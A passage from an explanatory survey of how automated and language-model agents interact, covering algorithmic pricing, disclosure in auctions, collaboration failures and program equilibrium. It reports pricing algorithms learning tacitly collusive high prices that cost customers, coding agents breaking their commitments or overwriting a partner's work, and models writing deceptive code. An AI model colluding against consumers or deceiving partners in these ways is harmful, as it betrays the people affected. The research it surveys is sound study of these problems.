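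Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller's price had been fixed. At a constant $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook about $127. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the margin to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered one. The prices kept rising because the product of the two factors was greater than 1, and neither program accounted for its own effect on the other's price. If bordeebook had used any factor below 1.0017, the same loop would have pushed both prices down.

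### Learning a price by trial and error

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, and anyone could see that the result was absurd. A program that learns its own rule can settle on a price that is too high but looks reasonable. Much of the research on this uses Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each price it may charge. The cell Q(s, a) holds its estimate of the total profit it will earn if it charges price a in state s and then continues with the best prices it knows. Later profits count for less than immediate ones. In each period, the program takes four steps:

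1. It finds the row for the current state, such as the prices both sellers charged last time.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row, but with probability ε it picks a price at random.
3. It observes its profit π and the new state s′.
4. It updates the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ × (highest value in row s′)]

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next period's profits. Suppose the cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04. The program is now slightly more likely to charge that price in that state. Learning is slow because each update changes only one cell.

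The rival's last price is part of the state, as the temperature might be for an ice-cream seller, and nothing in the table predicts the rival's next price. Whatever the program learns about its rival is therefore mixed into the values. Under certain conditions, Q-learning provably finds the best policy in an environment whose rules stay fixed. A rival that is also learning keeps changing those rules, so the proof no longer applies and researchers have to run the programs to see what happens.

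### What two Q-learners do to prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests such programs in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and in each period they set prices at the same time, each choosing from 15 options. Each program sees the two prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which economists treat as the competitive outcome, both firms charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92.

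The programs began by choosing at random and did so less and less often. A session normally ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers then calculated the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% in the combination studied most closely. A firm in this market earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so a gain of 85% means earning about 0.32. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

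The high prices mostly disappeared when the programs had no access to past prices or gave little weight to the future. With δ = 0.35, the gain was only 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for about 12 of those percentage points. This suggested that the high prices depended on how a rival would respond later.

Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained pricing programs and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, to about 1.54 on average if both had been charging 1.78. Both prices then rose back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish low ones. Many economists reserve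 the word "collusion" for such a scheme and don't use it for high prices alone.

### Punishment or habit?

The drop and recovery could have another cause. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and saw the same high prices and response to a price cut. They then stopped the programs from learning and ran further tests.

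When one program was forced to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, all 225 states led back to the same long-run prices. In those pairs, prices therefore returned to those levels after any disturbance, whether or not there was anything to punish.

The trained programs also faced a scripted opponent that keeps its price high until the other seller undercuts it, then prices competitively forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut this opponent and permanently lost its cooperation. A program with a working model of its opponent would have had a reason not to undercut it.

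Finally, they calculated the best plan against each frozen partner. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best plan, which could deviate for more than one period, earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own strategy.

This last result is the strongest evidence against the punishment theory, because if a rival could profit by undercutting, the threat of punishment can't be what stops it. The response to a price increase is weaker evidence, since a real punishment scheme may react to any departure from the usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover a profitable way to undercut.

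The two studies disagree about how close the programs come to a best response. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half their sessions, each program was playing a best response to the other along the path the two normally followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one pair, and believe the earlier check covered only one-step changes of strategy. They also stopped training after two million steps instead of waiting for strategies to settle. When they retrained five pairs under the earlier study's stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the result makes it unlikely that shorter training explains all of it.

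In both studies, high prices depended on the programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs and did not let them learn further, average prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Self-play agents in Hanabi failed in much the same way with partners they had not trained with. Calvano and colleagues let their rematched programs continue learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% at first, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Changing a program's rival therefore lowers prices only until the new pair has learned to keep them high.

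### Sellers that ignore each other altogether

Sellers can reach high prices even if they never look at each other's. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each experiment with prices as if they were the only seller in the market. Production costs nothing, and a seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells

d = 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′

The competitive price is 0.4 and the monopoly price is 0.8. Each program chooses among 91 prices by adding a bonus to the average profit that each price has earned so far. The bonus is larger for prices the program has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. A real monopolist using this method would eventually find its best price.

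With two sellers, each program has a misspecified model because it attributes the effect of its rival's price on its profits to chance. After two million periods, prices were close to 0.4 when profits were very noisy and indistinguishable from the monopoly level of 0.8 when there was little noise.

When there is little noise, two similar programs get similar results and tend to try the same prices at the same time. Suppose both charge 0.4 and sell 0.36 units each. If one seller alone raises its price to 0.5, its sales fall to 0.27, but if both do, each still sells 0.33. A seller that ignores its rival will then conclude that the increase barely reduces sales. The two final prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of simulations in the least noisy setting, compared with 3% in the noisiest.

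In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with simpler sellers that fit a straight line to their past sales. If the two prices have always moved together, a seller estimates that it loses 0.3 units of sales for each unit it adds to its price, instead of the true 0.9. It then charges 0.48 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.8. If the two prices have been unrelated, the seller correctly estimates 0.9, and both sellers settle at 0.48 / (2 × 0.9 − 0.6) = 0.4. In the full simulation, the programs create the correlation themselves, so these two cases are only a guide to what happens there.

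Random experimentation removes the problem. When both programs picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the price that had earned the most, prices were competitive at every noise level. This fits the earlier finding that Q-learners that also experimented at random and had no memory of past prices earned little more than competitive profits.

A seller can also consider what it would have earned at other prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites simulations in which programs that learned only from the prices they charged could keep prices near the monopoly level, while those that also updated the value of untried prices competed. In Hansen and colleagues' market, a seller charging 0.8 against a rival at 0.8 earns 0.19. If it could calculate that it would have earned 0.26 at a price of 0.53, it would lower its price. But it needs a model of demand that includes the effect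 of its rival's price to calculate that.

Hansen and colleagues' sellers earn less than they could, but each earns 0.192 at the monopoly price, a third more than the 0.144 it would earn under competition, so neither firm has an obvious reason to replace its software. This is a reason to doubt what *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes as the prevailing view, that programs which reach high prices without threats must be performing poorly and are therefore uninteresting as candidates for real pricing.

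Whether anyone has broken the law is a separate matter, because US courts look for an agreement between sellers. Tests for punishment can miss high prices that involve none, as *Learning to Charge More* points out, though customers pay the same with or without punishment.

### From simulations to real markets

An obvious objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs learn too slowly. With a moderate learning rate and amount of experimentation, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that pace, a million periods would take 114 years.

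Calvano and colleagues reply that prices begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their software in simulation first. Simulation training helps less than it seems to, because a program trained with one partner has to learn again with another. Relearning was faster, but it still took tens of thousands of periods, or several years of hourly price changes.

Better algorithms are a more convincing reply. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* studies a class of algorithms more advanced than Q-learning and finds that, in some runs, they learn collusive prices much faster. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a similar result for deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. It seemed to collude sooner than ordinary Q-learning, though with somewhat lower profits. When paired with an ordinary Q-learner, however,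 it exploited the slower program instead of colluding with it, so faster learning may help sellers collude only when both have it.

The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that most experiments use Q-learning even though there is no evidence that firms use it widely for pricing. Real firms also enter and leave markets, and when Calvano and colleagues let one firm do so at random, the profit gain fell below 60%. Having more prices to choose from weakens coordination too. With training fixed at two million steps, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices were 64% of the way to the monopoly level when there were 15 possible prices, but only 23% when there were 200. In both studies, prices or profits remained above the competitive level.

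Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). As *Learning to Charge More* reports, they found that adopting the software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had simply become better at judging what drivers would pay, it should also have raised the margins of stations without competitors. The result therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, but doesn't show how. Learned punishment, correlated experiments and plain rules for following a rival's price could all have produced it, and firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works.

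### Does knowing more about the others help?

Language-model agents start with knowledge from their training, and designers can tell them about other traders in plain words. The survey *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) describes an early experiment in which two language-model firms set prices. Their prices approached the competitive level when the firms could not communicate, and moved closer to the monopoly level when they could.

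*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested what happens when agents receive facts about each other instead of messages. One of its markets was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading a single unit. All six name a price once, at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair in turn trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

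With partial disclosure, agents saw how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, and with full disclosure they also saw everyone's exact value or cost. The table shows the share of possible gains that each of five models, out of the ten tested, achieved over 30 markets. In each auction, all six agents ran on the same model.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
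| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auctions still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs would have produced more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. Profitable pairs often failed to trade because the seller asked for more than the buyer offered. With full disclosure, sellers running on every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers running on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

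Suppose a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller's cost is $40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for $95 and the buyer may bid $45. They then fail to trade and lose a joint gain of $60. This is like the narrow street, where a vehicle benefits from going only if the other waits. A seller that knows the buyer's value knows how much the buyer could pay, but not how much it will offer. To predict the offer, the seller also has to consider what the buyer knows about the seller's cost and how the buyer will use that knowledge.

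In markets where even the least valuable efficient trade offered a large gain, full disclosure reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models and left it unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5. Where that gain was small, several models completed more trades under full disclosure. Erdogan and colleagues also mixed agents running different models. Full disclosure lowered the average auction result for all six pairings of the four models they used, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

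Exact information was more useful when good trades were hard to find. In a game where two agents exchanged two kinds of resource, exact information reduced GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of resource, it helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. There were so many possible exchanges that rankings were no longer enough to identify the best one. The effects also varied between models when two agents bargained over a price.

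A market designer could therefore reasonably start with rankings and add detail only if agents are missing good trades. The right amount of detail will depend on the model. These figures may not carry over to real markets, because the agents faced known payoffs and the values, costs and rankings that the researchers disclosed to them were always true. The reported margins of error reflect differences between markets but not variation in a model's answers to the same market.

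### A town where prices barely moved

Some agents hardly use their power to set prices. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked and shopped, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. The simulation recorded where every rupee went.

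The two-week runs had either few tourists or twelve times as many. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. Owners changed the price of about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items, whether the town was busy or quiet.

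Money given directly to agents did not circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of it 13 simulated days later. By two estimates, the agents spent 3–4% of the money, while people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

The agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 tool calls, so these steady prices are not evidence that the businesses were colluding or had found a good price and kept it. A Q-learner tries different prices because its designer programs it to experiment, but nothing required the town's owners to do so. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design also made prices sticky, and they did not separate that effect from the owners' lack of experimentation.

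The choice of model probably matters too. Most runs used the open model Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers replaced it with gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, including median wealth, which fell by 23%. Both models are fairly small, so more capable ones might adjust prices more readily. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable economic effect, though that test used only six matched pairs of runs. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but have not tested whether this would be enough.

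## What agents can learn by asking, disclosing and checking

Erdogan and colleagues gave the traders in their auctions accurate information about each other. Most agents have to get such information from the other agents, which may have reasons to mislead them. Even so, an agent can learn things from a message that it can't learn by watching, because a message can arrive before the counterpart has done anything and can describe things that only the counterpart sees.

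### When to believe a message

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't in itself lower the sender's payoff, it doesn't bind the sender, and the receiver can't check it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Suppose only one of the two vehicles in the narrow street can send a message, and it announces "I'm going". If the other vehicle believes this, it waits, and the sender does best by going. A sender that meant to wait would have no reason to announce "I'm going", because both vehicles would then wait and it would earn 0, instead of the 2 it earns if the other vehicle goes. The receiver can therefore believe the announcement, even though each vehicle would rather go first.

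Coordination is harder when both vehicles can announce. Suppose they announce at the same moment and follow their announcements if these differ. If the announcements match, each vehicle goes at random one time in four, which gives each an average payoff of 0.5. If the other vehicle announces "going" with probability q, announcing "going" earns 4 − 3.5q and announcing "waiting" earns 0.5 + 1.5q. The two are equal at q = 0.7. When both vehicles use that probability, their announcements differ in 42% of meetings and each averages 1.55, about three times what it would get without talking. A second round after matching announcements would raise the average to 1.93, but no number of rounds takes it above 2, the payoff for waiting while the other goes. Joseph Farrell analysed exchanges of this kind in 1987.

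Cheap talk carries no information in a one-off prisoner's dilemma between self-interested players, because a player that intends to defect gains if the other believes its promise to cooperate. Offers in a negotiation and messages between vehicles fall between this case and one where the agents have identical goals, though even those agents can misunderstand each other.

### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested this with pairs of language-model agents that had to get through a maze together. The maze is a 6 × 6 grid, and about 30% of its cells are walls. Each agent gets a copy with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents move one step at a time and must agree on each step before taking it. They have up to 50 turns and can write in any format. Another model then extracts the agreed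 route from the transcript, and a program checks it against the maze.

The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Half of the 32 models were close to perfect when they worked alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the two half-maps themselves. Almost every model did worse again when it held only one half and had to work with a copy of itself that held the other. Performance often dropped most for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones. But GPT-5's performance barely dropped when it worked with its copy, even on 8 × 8 and 10 × 10 mazes.

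Many failures began with a mismatch that neither agent noticed. In one exchange between two copies of Grok 3, one wrote coordinates with the row first and the other with the column first. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the first sign of the mismatch was a disagreement about walls.

When different models worked together, their score depended on which one spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening messages, o3 defined a coordinate system, said where the start was and asked for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly copied its style, stopped trying to build a shared map and planned one step at a time.

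The researchers then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weak model replaced it, which substantially improved the weak pair's score. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later to rescue two weak models helped less the longer they had already talked.

A broader test casts some doubt on the advantage of having the stronger model start. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 32 tasks in which information was split between the agents, including paths, questions about relationships and constraint puzzles. GPT-5 scored 0.93 when paired with a copy of itself, and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 with a copy. Together they scored 0.71 when GPT-5 started and 0.76 when GPT-4.1 nano did. For two other strong models paired with GPT-4.1 nano, the order made almost no difference.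 Starting with the stronger model may matter most in mazes, where the agents need a shared coordinate system.

Both studies found that stronger models tend to lose less by collaborating. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the weakest of 11 models lost about half of their solo performance. Failed pairs made four mistakes more often than successful ones: they stated facts that neither agent had been given, didn't ask for information they lacked, answered without combining their two views, and accepted an answer without reworking it. A prompt telling agents to avoid these mistakes closed about 38% of the gap (±14 points). On spatial tasks it closed 27%, but only 2% without the instruction to recheck the answer. On constraint puzzles, the instruction to ask questions made the most difference.

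### What to put in a message

An agent that says only what it would do leaves out how sure it is. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show with a small example why this matters. Alice and Bob have to decide whether the answer to a question is yes. There are three clues, each +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees the second, b₂. The probability of yes is

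0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the clues are +1, −1 and +1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out for her and she reports 0.70. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, adds his own clue and reports 0.55. From this, Alice infers that b₂ is −1 and arrives at 0.45, so the better answer is no. If they could say only "yes" or "no", Alice would say yes, and Bob would say yes whatever his clue was, so Alice would learn nothing from him and say yes again. Agents that can share only their proposed answers choose the worse one in a quarter of all cases.

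This works because each report is exactly right given what the speaker knows. Language models' stated probabilities are less reliable. In the maze task, three of the four models that Shi and colleagues tested did no better, or did worse, when they exchanged probabilities for each move than when they just proposed a move. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each report, using the previous speaker's report as well. Average success after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

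Some of that gain came from a pattern in the mazes, where the right move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, so some of its gain seems to have come from something else. The trained correction also needs past cases with known answers, which an agent meeting a stranger won't have.

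Sending everything did not work either. Two models that passed on their full responses almost never solved a maze, though one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, solved more than 85% of mazes when it worked alone with the full map. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tested four models on longer team tasks, also found that more communication did not mean better collaboration.

### Coding agents that share a codebase

Programming offers a more practical test because software can check whether two agents' work fits together. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each add a different feature to the same open-source program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same lines or to code that depends on those lines. The agents work in separate copies and can message each other at any time. They succeed if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

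Across 652 tasks, pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet succeeded no more often than agents that could not communicate. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, in which two edits to the same lines clash. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 52% otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. One pair, for example, divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

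Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the cause. In 42% of them, the largest group, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but the other acted on wrong expectations about it. In another 32%, an agent broke its own commitments, and in the remaining 26% the agents failed to share information or answer questions. The sample is small, and sorting the failures required judgement. The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible because it teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, and an agent can't see its partner's copy of the code. They suggest making claims checkable, for instance by pasting in the first line of a new function, which shows its name and inputs.

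In the version of their paper presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three in ten. Splitting the work therefore isn't enough to explain the agents' failures.

Newer models still have the problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on harder pairs of requests from developers who don't know about each other. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to connect, so the agents fail if, for example, one writes a function that returns a list and the other expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions to the two requests clash, but a careful design satisfies both. The table shows how often the combined code met both requests.

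| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, best of four message set-ups | 32% | 77% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Six other combinations of open models and coding software showed the same pattern. The tasks were all designed to require coordination, so the results don't show how often such clashes happen in ordinary work. Opus 4.8 also has stronger successors.

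In 88% of the conversations about contradictory requests, the agents discussed the code they were both changing, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But they tended to check for messages only at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Late reading can't explain CooperBench's results, since its software put every message into the recipient's next prompt. Giving each agent the other's request helped far more than a message channel alone. When they had both requests, the agents usually decided who would own the disputed code, and runs in which they did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

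Seeing what a partner did without knowing why could even do harm. When agents worked in turn and could see the history of earlier edits, they overwrote their partner's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% without the history. Transcripts suggest that the second agent judged its partner's edits against its own request and mistook them for failed attempts to carry it out. A sentence explaining the partner's request might have prevented that.

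Warnings need to be specific. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) found that a vague warning about another agent's work had about the same effect as no warning. A planner that gave the agents separate parts of the code and fixed the merge order did better than either, but it needs someone with authority over all the agents. Agents seem willing to communicate. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gave 13 models a message board without telling them to use it, and found that agents communicated voluntarily, in a way similar to human social learning.

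### Turning a belief into a change of plan

An agent that understands its partner but doesn't adjust its own actions needs something other than a better model of that partner. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues built an agent for this problem in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026). It plays a version of the Overcooked kitchen game without exchanging messages, so it can learn about its partner only from the partner's actions.

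A language model chooses the agent's next skill, such as chopping or washing plates, and simpler software carries it out step by step. A separate program estimates which skill the partner is carrying out, using type-based reasoning with skills in place of types. It bases its prior on the skills the partner seems to have completed so far. For each skill, the likelihood of an observed action is the probability that our own agent would take that action while carrying out that skill.

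Suppose the agent gives an 80% probability to "chopping" and 20% to "washing", and the partner then walks to the sink. If a chopper would do that 5% of the time and a washer 60% of the time, the probability of washing rises to 75%. The program also flags the move as very unlikely under its earlier estimate. If that estimate was stable and confident, and the agent is in the middle of a skill, the program interrupts the skill and asks the language model for a new plan. A minimum interval between interruptions stops the agent from constantly changing plans.

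The researchers compared this agent with ProAgent, an existing language-model planner without the Bayesian belief. In the Open kitchen, both identified the partner's skill correctly nearly 80% of the time. When their estimates were right, ProAgent still chose or continued an unsuitable skill in 41% of decisions, compared with 20% for the new agent. In the Ring kitchen, the figures were 38% and 28%. Since the new agent's estimates were no more accurate, its gain came from acting on them better.

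Tests that removed parts of the system support this. With one group of partners in the Open kitchen, the full agent averaged 1,533 points. It averaged 1,405 when the belief could interrupt it but was left out of the language model's prompt, 1,190 when the belief was only in the prompt, and 1,080 with neither. But scores varied widely between runs, and in one of the nine settings the agent without any belief scored highest. Replanning at fixed intervals or after certain events often earned similar rewards, but it usually took tens of interruptions per game, sometimes more than a hundred, while the belief-based trigger needed fewer than ten.

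The combination did not make up for a weak planner. The new agent beat both agents trained by reinforcement learning in only two of the nine settings, and it scored close to zero in a kitchen where each cook depends entirely on the other. A similar trigger might also help coding agents by letting a message that contradicts an agent's plan interrupt its work, rather than go unread until the task is done.

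### What an agent's card tells others

Agents can also disclose facts about themselves before they start working together. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that gives the agent's name, provider, version and network address. The card also lists the agent's skills, the formats it accepts and how callers must prove who they are.

The provider writes the card and can sign it digitally. A reader can then confirm that the card came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the agent is any good at the skills the provider lists.

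The card also leaves out much of what another agent would most want to know. The protocol lets agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools, and the card does not have to state the agent's instructions or goals. Two purchasing agents with opposite bargaining instructions could publish identical cards. Their users would want those instructions kept private, because a seller who knew a buyer's price limit could hold out for that price. The provider decides when to change the version number, so the card may not show that the underlying model has changed.

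Davidson and colleagues object more broadly that nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation, or force agents with different owners to follow one. A card can tell an agent how to reach an unfamiliar agent and what to ask it for, but the two may still have to work out which number in a coordinate pair is the row.

A lasting identifier connects an agent to its past behaviour, which a self-description can't do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a test of this kind of reputation, in which agents meet new partners who can see how they treated earlier ones. Reputation gives an agent a reason to behave well towards someone it will never meet again. It works poorly if an agent with a bad record can register under a new name. An agent's record may also no longer reflect how it behaves if the provider updates the agent and keeps the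 name.

If agents can prove facts about themselves, a partner can also learn from what they don't disclose. For example, three equally common kinds of agent might keep 90%, 60% and 30% of their agreements, and be able to prove their record without using any resources. If none of them discloses its record, a partner expects an agent to keep 60% of its agreements. The most reliable kind gains by disclosing, which lowers the average among the rest to 45%. The middle kind then gains by disclosing too, so a partner can conclude that any agent that still hasn't disclosed its record keeps only 30%. Economists call this unravelling. It breaks down if proof takes a lot of resources, or if the partner can't tell whether an agent had anything to disclose.

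### Agents that read each other's code

The most complete disclosure would be an agent's own code. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this would make possible in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, each program receives the text of the other as input, and the programs then choose the actions. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. Consider this program:

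*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program alone. This is a program equilibrium, and it produces cooperation in a single round between purely selfish players. A similar program could settle who goes first in the narrow street. If it includes the rule "if our texts match, the vehicle with the lower registration number goes", two vehicles with identical programs can use their different numbers to break the tie.

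This approach works only if the programs' texts match exactly. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two equally cooperative programs defect against each other. Independent developers would have to agree on one text beforehand, and conventions of this kind fail between strangers.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of comparing the programs' texts. Its program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No program can exploit FairBot as long as the proof system is sound.

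Two FairBots also cooperate, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making P true. The formal system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. Their code can be quite different, as long as each searches for proofs in a suitable way. The original version allowed an unlimited search, but Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

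FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot.

Running the other program is simpler than proving things about it, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. With a small probability, such as 5%, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. At 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. Two such programs always cooperate, and a program that always defects would earn only 1.2 on average against one of them.

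These methods need code whose behaviour a program can prove or simulate. The weights of a large language model are readable in principle, but nobody can prove from billions of numbers what the model will do. Simulating it would require the hidden prompt as well as the weights. A language-model agent could instead write a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models in games of this kind. Some of the programs the models wrote were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive. Deceptive code is a particular risk if the reader is a language model, because it may trust a misleading name or comment that a proof search would ignore.

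## Choosing an action when the model may be wrong

If an agent can't read its counterpart's code, its model of the counterpart may be wrong. Statistical tests can detect a bad model, but only after enough observations, and the agent has to keep acting in the meantime. It can choose the best response to the model, ignore the model and play safe, or do something in between.

### How much to bet on a model

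In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. An agent that plays each move a third of the time averages 0 whatever its opponent does. Suppose the agent models its opponent as playing rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. If the model is right, the agent can average 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round by always playing paper. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent scores −1 every round.

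The simplest compromise is to play paper with probability w and the even mix otherwise. This earns an average of 0.4w if the model is right and −w in the worst case, so the agent risks 2.5 points for every point it could gain, whatever w is. If the opponent either fits the model or always plays scissors, playing paper scores better on average than the even mix only when the model has more than a 71% chance of being right.

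But the agent can get more for the same risk:

| Strategy | Average if the model is right | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with weight 1/3, even mix otherwise | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, no scissors | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | −1 |

The third strategy earns twice as much as the second because it never plays scissors, which loses to the opponent's favourite move. It plays rock often enough to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors. It earns two thirds of the maximum gain while taking a third of the maximum risk.

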